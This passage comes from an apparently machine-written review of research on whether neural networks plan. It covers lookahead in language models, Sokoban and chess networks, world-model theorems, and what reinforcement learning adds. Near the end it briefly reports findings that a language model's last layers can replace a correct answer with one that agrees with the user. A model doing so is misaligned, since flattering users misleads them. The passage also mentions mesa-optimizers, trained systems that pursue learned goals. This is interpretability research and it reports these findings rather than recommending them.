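Most of the effect that the "accountant" features have on "an" must pass through intermediate steps, because it became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen boosted those features while freezing all the others. This is evidence against the features mainly promoting "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is harder to believe in their second task, where the model reads that there were 5 dogs and then 4 left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are".

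On this task, the smaller models could forecast the later word without planning for it. They made mistakes like "there are 1 dog". They had worked out the right number, and produced it even after the wrong verb, but had not used it to choose the verb.

The method worked less well in Spanish, where the task was to choose between "el" and "la". The models never got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the interventions had little effect because few features for the upcoming noun were active.

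These plans extend only one word past the word the model is choosing. Writing "an" does nothing to bring about "accountant". It only keeps the sentence grammatical once the noun is more or less settled. So the model chooses the current word because of a later one, but nothing suggests that it compares the continuations that "a" and "an" would lead to.

### Rhyme in open models

Rhyming couplets test lookahead over a longer stretch of text. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. In the larger models, the rhyme seemed to have little influence on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line break made the models attend to the first line and retrieve the sound they had to match.

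Hanna and Ameisen then turned down the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and turned up those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. If the models were also planning backward, the new wording of the second line should have suited the new rhyme better than the old wording did. To check, they removed the last word from both versions of that line and had the model finish each one, with the features still adjusted to favor the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from either version.

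They did find some preparation over shorter distances. For example, boosting a feature for "night" could make a model write "in the night". But when they boosted such features in unrelated story fragments, only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the intended word, made sense, and had earlier words that led up to it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan if it pointed to a specific later word and if suppressing it removed that word, changed the next word and changed at least one other word in between. No feature met all these conditions, and those for "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write that word. The researchers therefore concluded that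 the model had improvised the rhyme.

The same model did plan when it wrote some Python programs. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1 because it counts from 0. The model was about to write a comma, followed by a sorting rule that would contain "1". When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the rule. They examined 60 correct programs by the model and classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The other 36 didn't clearly fit either description.

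Maar and colleagues came to a much more positive conclusion about 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the network's activity over lines with one rhyme sound, such as "-ing", and over lines with another, such as "-ight". They then used the difference to push the model from one rhyme towards the other, a method called steering:

$$x' = x + 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ing}})$$

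Here $x$ is the activity at a single token near the end of the first line, and $x'$ is its replacement. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing." With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so steering changed the line from the third word onwards.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. With the first line gone, only the remaining words of the second line could favour one rhyme over another. Every model still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

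In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated where models keep information about the rhyme. They tested 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, and did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time, but none of the other 13 models switched more than 7% of the time. Most of those 13 did switch when the activity at the last word of the first line was replaced instead. The percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large to be an accident of the sample. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the line break held information about the rhyme that the models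 evidently didn't use.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers intervened. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, usually in the early layers. At the line break it worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which is consistent with Ma and Rui's result. Changing the activity at a word in an early layer is much like changing the word itself. If steering makes a model process "fright" as "fear", and it then rhymes with "fear", it may just be responding to a different first line. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has already computed something about the next line, because a line break has no sound of its own. However, a model that keeps attending to the first line could still take the rhyme into account when choosing its words, so the lack of an effect at the line break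 doesn't rule out planning.

The studies also differ in what they count as planned. Nainani and colleagues required a feature that points to a particular word, so a model that had chosen a rhyme sound but not yet a word would fail their test. Smaller models do seem to settle on sounds. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they could change the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Steering towards a rhyme sound worked better. This may explain why tests with the carrot couplet found a planned word in Claude 3.5 Haiku but none in Gemma-2-2B.

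This can't explain why Hanna and Ameisen found so little backward planning, because they did look for sounds. Their test may have been too insensitive. They kept the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, so help from the wording of the second line could easily have gone unnoticed. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, but a model could pass their test without planning. If it improvised until a rhyming word happened to fit and then ended the line, its lines would stop where a rhyme came easily, which is enough to pass. A phrase like "in the night" also gets the same credit as a whole line built around its last word.

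In many open models, the rhyme probably influences the wording, mostly near the end of the line. The evidence that a model picks a specific word before starting the line, and then writes towards it, comes mainly from a few examples in Claude.

Planning for one kind of word doesn't seem to carry over to another. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of a planned rhyme to two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Those heads contributed little when the model planned its answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen argue that models learn each kind of planning separately, when it reduces the training loss enough to be worth the capacity it uses. Whether a model plans would then depend on the task. For example, English text requires a choice between "a" and "an" far more often than it requires a rhyme to complete a couplet.

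### Base models and post-trained models

If prediction could only imitate planning, base models should fail these tests and post-trained models should pass them. Three of the studies compared the two directly:

| Test | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| "A" or "an", Qwen-3 (Hanna and Ameisen) | Slightly better at "an" from 1.7B upwards | Slightly worse |
| "Is" or "are", Qwen-3 (Hanna and Ameisen) | Know the number but never become reliable at "is" | Reliable at "is" in the larger models |
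| Python tasks, Gemma-2-2B (Nainani and colleagues) | Solved 7 of 13 planned and all 11 improvised tasks | Solved all 24 |
| Couplets, four model families (Maar and colleagues) | Wording leads to the rhyme more often than chance | Rhyme more often and generally show stronger planning |
| Questions with a noun as the answer, same families (Maar and colleagues) | Steering changes the noun and the article before it | The same, with a stronger effect when the question allows either noun |

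The base models don't fail these tasks, and they did slightly better than the post-trained versions at choosing between "a" and "an", probably because that task resembles ordinary text. The "is" or "are" task involves arithmetic, which post-training emphasises. For the base models, however, Hanna and Ameisen compared only the answers, and a model can sometimes get the article right without representing the noun that follows.

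Maar and colleagues' experiment on questions provides causal evidence that models look ahead. They steered models from an answer such as "an eye" towards "a heart" before the answer began, and all 23 models, including the base ones, shifted towards the article that fits the new noun. However, the difference between questions about eyes and questions about hearts may contain some direct information about the article, so steering could change the article without changing the noun the model anticipates.

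Nainani and colleagues also found planning features in the base version of Gemma-2-2B. One task was to write a program for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Before writing its formula, the base model had features for the "2" in the correct version and features for a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula with the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. The base model already had the right plan, and post-training seems to have helped the model use it instead of the wrong one.

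Another program had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. The post-trained model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned to use Python's "max" function. The researchers found no sign of the better plan, sorting, in the base model. So post-training may sometimes add a plan that the base model would not form for the same task.

The scores on the Python tasks are less informative than these two cases. The post-trained model has a perfect record because Nainani and colleagues kept only the tasks it had solved. The tasks it solved by planning may also just be harder.

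Together, these comparisons are good evidence that learning to predict text can produce some planning, at least over a few words or a short piece of code. Some doubt remains because recent base models may have learned from text that RL-trained models wrote. The comparisons also can't show what RL adds, because post-training usually combines RL with supervised fine-tuning, and either could have caused the improvements.

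Post-training also seems to change when a model starts preparing its reply. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with its post-trained version, using a method that lists the words a network's activity makes it more likely to say, immediately or later. Both models were given a message from someone who had taken Tylenol and whose pain was now gone. While the post-trained model was still reading, its list included "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg. The base model's list had words like "pain" and "now" for both doses. In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also ranked higher in the post-trained model before it began to reply. The base model gave similar replies but tended to represent their content only once it was writing them.

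A likely explanation is that a base model is trained to predict the user's words as well as the reply, while a post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's words and can use that part of the text to prepare its answer. The researchers didn't test whether these early assessments affect how the model words its reply, so the assessments are evidence of early preparation but not yet of backward planning.

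## Planning in networks trained on games and puzzles

Language models are trained on many written plans before RL starts, so it is hard to tell what the reward adds. Networks that learn a game from reward alone are a cleaner test, because they are not trained on written plans and their designers can leave out any built-in planning mechanism. If such a network still learns to plan, then reward can produce planning without human text.

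### A puzzle that punishes short-sighted moves

Most of this research uses Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle on which classical planners still beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the usual research version, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight room. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target can permanently block another box's only route.

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Arthur Guez and his colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on 900,000 of these levels. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The training was model-free, and the network had no built-in procedure for listing possible moves or simulating their results. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries internal activity from one step to the next. It runs its three layers three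 times before each move, and the researchers call each run a tick.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an earlier design with a built-in simulator of future positions. When made to stand still for a few steps at the start of each level, the trained network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, although waiting gave it no new information about the puzzle.

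A lookup table would gain nothing from extra time, but extra time might help for reasons other than planning, for instance by letting information spread across the board. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether it was planning.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design, then trained linear probes to predict two things about each square of the board from the network's activity at that square. The first was whether the player would later step onto the square, and from which direction. The second was whether the player would later push a box off the square, and in which direction.

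The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network itself had computed much of what it was going to do. The predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The researchers then watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first drew a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers gave the network five extra steps, or 15 ticks, before its first move, the arrows became better predictions of what it went on to do.

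Finally, Bush and colleagues tried to change the network's plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to its activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they made these changes in the last layer, the player took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, and the box took the long route 80.6% of the time. With random patterns of similar strength, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

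The network therefore represents where its moves will lead, revises that representation when a route won't work, and acts on it. This meets the definition of planning used here. Bush and colleagues also found that the network began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as its plans became readable, as we would expect if extra time helps by improving the plans.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a more demanding test on standard levels instead of specially built ones. In 82.5% of cases, changing the plan for a box could send it in at least one of the three other directions. Changing the plan for the player's steps worked in only 20.7% of cases. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go, and the probe could predict those movements 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

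The same paper reports that early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and making the network wait six steps before it starts moving removes about three quarters of the early circles. The network had apparently learned to give itself more time to compute before making a move it couldn't undo.

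### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went beyond probes and worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network's activity is arranged in 96 channels, each a grid matching the board. In 59 of them, a high value at a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. For example, if the "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, a box that reaches the square will get pushed right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

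The network builds a path in these channels as follows:

1. It marks a first square or two beside each box and each target.
2. A small set of weights extends each path by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Other, weaker weights let the path turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also carry these values back along it, which erases the last few squares and lets another route grow.
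4. If two routes lead away from the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

The researchers confirmed the last step by cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, after which both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer walls).

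The weights that extend a path encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, which is part of a world model. The network learned this through model-free training, with no objective of predicting positions.

It is less clear whether the network searches. The earlier paper found no sign that it compares the value of several plans, though with low confidence. The later work shows that routes do compete. The reward penalised every step, and the network learned a process that tends to save steps, but it doesn't appear to add up the penalties for each route. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

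Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, an AI safety term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The internal planning is well established, but the evidence for a learned goal is weaker. They argue that the path channels also work somewhat like a value function, an estimate of expected reward. However, the network has only ever played one game, so it is hard to distinguish what it pursues from what it has practised.

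### Looking ahead in chess

The best evidence from a larger network comes from Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program, but the network can choose a move without the search after processing the position once. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer, like a language model, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board.

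The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it, the pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. A player who doesn't see the rook move has no reason to give up the knight.

If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about the rook move before it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers replaced its activity at a single square with activity from a slightly altered position. At the square where the third move would land, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller at nearly all other squares.

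They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single weight that links these squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or lower. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

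This is good evidence that the network chooses some moves because of what it will play later. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so they don't know whether the network compares alternatives. They also chose positions where looking ahead was especially likely to help.

Leela is not a clean case of learning from reward, however. The version they studied learned to imitate a search program. The program, guided by an earlier network, explored each position and counted how many times it tried each move. Training then minimised

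$$L = -\sum_{m} \frac{N(m)}{N}\,\log p(m)$$

where $N(m)$ is the number of times the search tried move $m$, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $p(m)$ is the probability that the network gives to $m$. If the search spent 80 of 100 tries on the knight move, the network should give that move a probability of 0.8. This is the pretraining loss with the search's preferences in place of the next word. The search itself relied on estimates of who would win, which came from the results of earlier games, so outcomes did enter the process, but mostly at one remove.

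Leela's network learned to represent later moves and use them, although its training target gave the search's preferred first moves and left out the later moves the search had considered. This counts against the view that imitation can copy only the appearance of planning. On Butlin's account, the network may still be a mimic of the search program, even though it looks ahead.

The chess network Leela sometimes has the right move in a middle layer but outputs a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in 8,648 difficult puzzles by reading off the move that each layer would choose. The look-ahead mechanism was working in these positions too. The right moves were mostly sacrifices, and the last layers replaced them with safer moves. When the network's preference for safety was weakened, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

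When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on these positions, it gave an average of 93.1% of its tries to the right move, so the training target did not cause the network's errors. The likelier cause is a preference for safe moves that worked well in ordinary games. A network can therefore contain a working look-ahead mechanism while other factors determine its move.

### What competence implies about world models

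Studying a network's internals is slow, and each study covers one network and one game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, whatever its design or training.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

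Given these assumptions, someone who can only watch what the agent does when given different goals can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error of the estimate $\hat{P}$ has a limit:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The estimate of that 70% probability will be within about 0.22 of the true value if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and within about 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 steps.

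The proof offers a perfect agent a choice of bets. The agent will press the button ten times, and it can bet either that the door will open at most $r$ times or that it will open more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, "more than" is the better bet, because it comes true 65% of the time. When $r$ is 7, "at most" is better, at 62%. If the agent switches bets between 6 and 7, the button must work between about 65% and 74% of the time. More presses narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole model.

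Goals that take only one step don't have this consequence. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all of them while its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. This fits Butlin's point about bandit problems, where a system learns from reward but never has to set up a later step.

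The requirement to do well on every goal is strict. But in a small simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model of that world from agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals.

Aran Nayebi's November 2026 post on Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning blog, *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, describes a proof that doing well on average is enough. The proof, in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), also covers agents that act partly at random and agents that see only part of their surroundings. Suppose an agent watches somebody put a key in a drawer on one occasion and take it out on another. The closed drawer looks the same both times. If the agent has to bet on whether opening it will reveal a key, it can't do well on both occasions unless its memory distinguishes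 them.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, reach a similar result by assuming that a tester can restart the world and question the agent again. The results differ in what they assume and in what they recover:

| Proof | What the agent sees | How well it must do | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Everything | Near the best possible on every goal | Approximate probabilities of what each action leads to |
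| Nayebi | Everything | Near the best possible on average | Approximate probabilities of what each action leads to |
| Nayebi | Only part | Near the best possible on average | A memory of whatever past events change its predictions |
| Goyal and Yadav | Only part, with restarts | The best possible on a rich set of goals | A model that predicts what it will see |

When an agent sees only part of the world, different hidden rules can produce the same observations, so Nayebi doesn't claim that the agent's behaviour reveals the true rules. Nayebi agrees that one-step goals are too easy to require a world model. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm by comparing the temperature with a setting, without predicting anything.

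### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows a world model exists in the agent's policy, but doesn't show that the agent plans with it. For example, a variant of Shannon's dictionary could list the best action for every situation and every goal. Someone could recover the 70% from its entries about the button, so it contains a world model in the theorem's sense. But like the original dictionary, it doesn't plan, because it never represents the door opening.

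Saying that a network "contains" a world model is a weak claim. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to everything from video generators to policies that hold a model only implicitly. To plan, a system must itself represent the consequences of its actions and act on them. The Sokoban experiments tested for this.

The theorem doesn't apply to Sokoban, because a box stuck in a corner can never return to the middle of the room. The Sokoban network also had only one kind of goal. The two lines of research therefore support each other only loosely. The theorem gives a reason to expect world models in versatile agents, and the experiments show one example of a partial model in use.

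### How far the results carry over to language models

Research on the internals of the Sokoban network shows that reward can produce planning, which had been in doubt, but not that it usually does. Planning is unusually valuable in Sokoban, and the network's grid of activity matches the board, which gives the network a natural place to represent a plan. A simpler recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of levels in the DeepMind study. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network trained on a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

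The grid also made the plan easy to find, because researchers could guess that the network would store information about a square at that square's position. The network was also small, with only 1.3 million parameters. A language model has thousands of times as many, and researchers have no comparable map of where it would store a plan to repair a program or book a trip.

RL on a language model also starts with a network that already does some looking ahead, whereas the Sokoban network had to learn planning from scratch. Reward might therefore strengthen a mechanism the model learned in pretraining, or teach it to write out plans as text, without creating any new planning in its internal activity. Leela suggests that a network can also acquire look-ahead by imitating a system that has it, and language models trained on the outputs of reasoning models could acquire it the same way.

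The failure Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela may carry over more directly to language models. They cite studies in which a correct answer can be read from a language model's middle layers, but the last layers replace it with one that agrees with the user or copies a mistake in the prompt. If so, finding a plan inside a language model would not be enough to predict what it will do.

The theorem holds for any training method, not just RL. Its conditions are hard to check for a language model that acts on the web, where the rules change and some actions are irreversible. But if a model could achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, it would have to contain information about the consequences of its actions, contrary to Sutton's claim that language models have no world model. The theorem would not show whether that information came from pretraining or from reward.

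## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model's planning

Base models can already look ahead by a few words, so RL doesn't have to create planning from nothing. It could teach a model to find plans it couldn't find before, or to reliably find plans it used to find only occasionally. Or the model might already have the skills it needs, such as checking a step or backing out of a dead end, and RL might teach it when to use them.

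Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by testing what a model can do without RL. If RL only adds reliability, the starting model should solve nearly all the same problems given enough attempts. If RL only improves when the model uses skills it already has, steering the starting model towards the right skill at the right moment should recover most of the improvement. If neither extra attempts nor steering accounts for the improvement, RL has probably added a new ability.

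### Planning as finding a path

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) reduce planning to finding a path through a graph, which lets them prove what imitation and RL each do. Each node is a situation, and an arrow from one node to another is an action. In Blocksworld, every arrangement of the blocks is a node and every legal move is an arrow. A small transformer, never trained on ordinary text, reads a starting node and a target, then writes a path one node at a time. It is trained first to imitate example paths and then with RL.

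The proofs assume that the network's choice of the next node depends only on the target and the current node. Under that assumption, the network that imitates the examples best simply reproduces how often they made each choice:

$$P(k \mid i, j) = \frac{N_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{i,j,k'}}$$

Here $i$ is the target, $j$ is the current node, and $N_{i,j,k}$ is the number of times the example paths to $i$ go from $j$ to $k$. If no example path to $i$ passes through $j$, these counts are all zero and imitation does not constrain the network's output there.

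For example, suppose a graph has four nodes, with arrows from a to b, b to d, a to c and c to d, so there are two paths from a to d. If all ten training examples for that pair are a-b-d, the network learns to go from a to b whenever the target is d. It learns nothing about what to do at c, so it may fail when asked for a path from c to d, even though that path is a single step.

RL can fix this. Wang and colleagues prove that if a valid path earns 1, an invalid path earns 0 and there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy gradient update is the same as imitating the correct paths that the model has just written. The advantage over ordinary imitation therefore comes entirely from new examples. If the network happens to try a-c-d, the path earns a reward and adds to the counts:

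| Current node, with d as the target | After imitating a-b-d | After RL has also found a-c-d |
|---|---|---|
| a | Go to b | Go to b or c |
| b | Go to d | Go to d |
| c | Undetermined | Go to d |

The last row solves the path from c to d, which the network never practised as a problem of its own.

However, the network has to try a-c-d before it can learn from it. A perfect imitator would give c a probability of zero at node a, so it would never go there and would learn nothing from RL. Real networks don't reach exactly zero. If the network goes to c 1% of the time and then picks d a quarter of the time, it writes a-c-d in one attempt out of 400. Eight attempts would include that path about 2% of the time, and 1,000 attempts about 92% of the time. Clay and colleagues' film quotation showed the same dependence on the starting model.

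In the main experiment, on a graph with 100 nodes, the network trained on about a fifth of the connected pairs. Further training to imitate the same examples steadily lowered its accuracy on the other pairs, while training with policy gradient raised it.

The Blocksworld test is weaker evidence. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, and every legal move appeared at least once in the 50,000 example paths. After imitation, the network's weights still represented the rarer moves poorly, and policy gradient improved those representations. But the network had trained on every pair of arrangements, and Wang and colleagues measured how well it had learned the legal moves, not how often its plans worked.

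These results also don't show that RL made the network plan. The proofs hold even for a table with one entry for each pair of target and current node, much like Shannon's dictionary of chess positions. In such a table, RL would fill in more of the entries correctly without adding any representation of where a move leads.

### Losing alternatives

Once the network can produce both routes from a to d, both earn the same reward. If one batch of attempts happens to contain more a-b-d than expected, the update makes that route more likely. The next batch will then probably contain even more of it, and nothing restores the balance. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, the choice among correct next steps never becomes more even. In their experiment, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and kept losing variety until it wrote only one path for each pair. As variety fell,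 its accuracy on unseen pairs began to fall too.

GRPO should behave differently at that point, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. The drift should therefore stop on problems the model always solves, but can continue on those it solves only sometimes.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves some variety, at a price. Training with the penalty settles where each next step $k$ has a probability of zero or one that follows

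$$q(k) \propto q_0(k)\, e^{\,p(k)/\lambda}$$

where $q_0(k)$ is the starting model's probability for that step, $p(k)$ is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model goes from a to b 99% of the time and to c 1% of the time. If both routes work, the odds stay at 99 to 1, so the rare route survives. If b turns out to be a dead end, a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) lets the probability of c rise to 99.6%, but a strong one ($\lambda = 1$) holds it at 2.7%. A strong penalty can therefore keep a model from adopting the only plan that works.

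Q-learning, the family of methods that includes DQN, avoids this trade-off in theory. It estimates the value of each step instead of making whole successful paths more likely. With a reward only for the outcome, it failed almost completely on these graphs. The estimate for going from j to k depends on what is possible from k, so a jump along a nonexistent arrow can look as good as a legal step. When Wang and colleagues penalised each illegal step and rewarded reaching the target, the estimates converged to 1 for every legal step towards the target. At node a, both b and c would get a value of 1, so neither would displace the other. This version also did clearly better than policy gradient on unseen pairs. However, it learned more slowly when RL introduced pairs missing from the imitation data, and it needs a program that can check every step, which few real tasks provide.

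### What many attempts reveal

The dispute about full-sized language models mostly concerns mathematics and code, and researchers usually frame it in terms of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

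$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one answer out of four is correct, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or 50%.

A model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@256. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any given attempt, while model B always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, B averages 80% and A averages 5%. With 256 attempts per problem, A solves practically all of them and B still solves 80%.

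Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in real models. On mathematics they compared base models with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. The RL-trained versions did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. In one of their own training runs, which started from Qwen2.5-7B, the scores on 821 new problems changed like this:

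| RL training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on a single attempt came in the first 150 steps, with very little loss at 256 attempts. Later training raised the single-attempt score by about three points but lowered the 256-attempt score by more than four. RL doesn't always cause such a loss. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three ended very slightly above the base model at 256 attempts.

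On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. One objection is that a model with so many attempts may hit on the answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find one in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. For five of the six that they could judge, the base model had at least one sound solution. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for code, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, and the same reversal appeared there. (The code and image tests started from models that had already had further training, not from base models.)

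Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Their explanation, which resembles the four-node graph, is that there are so many possible texts that a model can only search near what it already tends to write. Answers far from that are usually nonsense and get no reward.

By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Imitation therefore widened the range of problems a model could solve, while RL did not. Like Leela's look-ahead, this is evidence against the view that imitation copies only appearances. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned partly through RL, so the result doesn't show that imitation could have produced those abilities without RL.

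### Longer training

One reply is that these training runs were too short. In 2025 a team at the chip company NVIDIA released ProRL, a set of small models trained with RL for much longer than usual. The team argued that base models match RL-trained models mainly in subjects that their earlier training covered well, and that long RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do in other subjects. ProRL uses the penalty for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the model being trained, so the model can move further from its starting point than the formula for a fixed penalty would allow.

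*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes several members of the ProRL team, later tested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts at a problem. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, it succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

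The first version of ProRL was an exception on three puzzles, where it still led the base model at the largest number of attempts shown. One was boxnet, where the model has to direct several agents that move boxes to their targets, a task much closer to planning than most of the mathematics in this dispute. But on a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, then fell behind, with 30% to the base model's 40%, after 1,024 attempts.

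ProRL started from a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with RL. Its comparison therefore shows what more RL adds to such a model, but not what RL adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model on the same 103,000 mathematics problems, one with RL and the other by imitating worked solutions. The RL model did better on several tests when given few attempts per problem, but the imitation model solved a wider range of problems when given many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the RL model led by 41% to 36% with one attempt, and the imitation model led by 67% to 55% with 256. The imitation model had the advantage of learning from solutions supplied from outside, while the RL model had to find its own.

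### Where new abilities could come from

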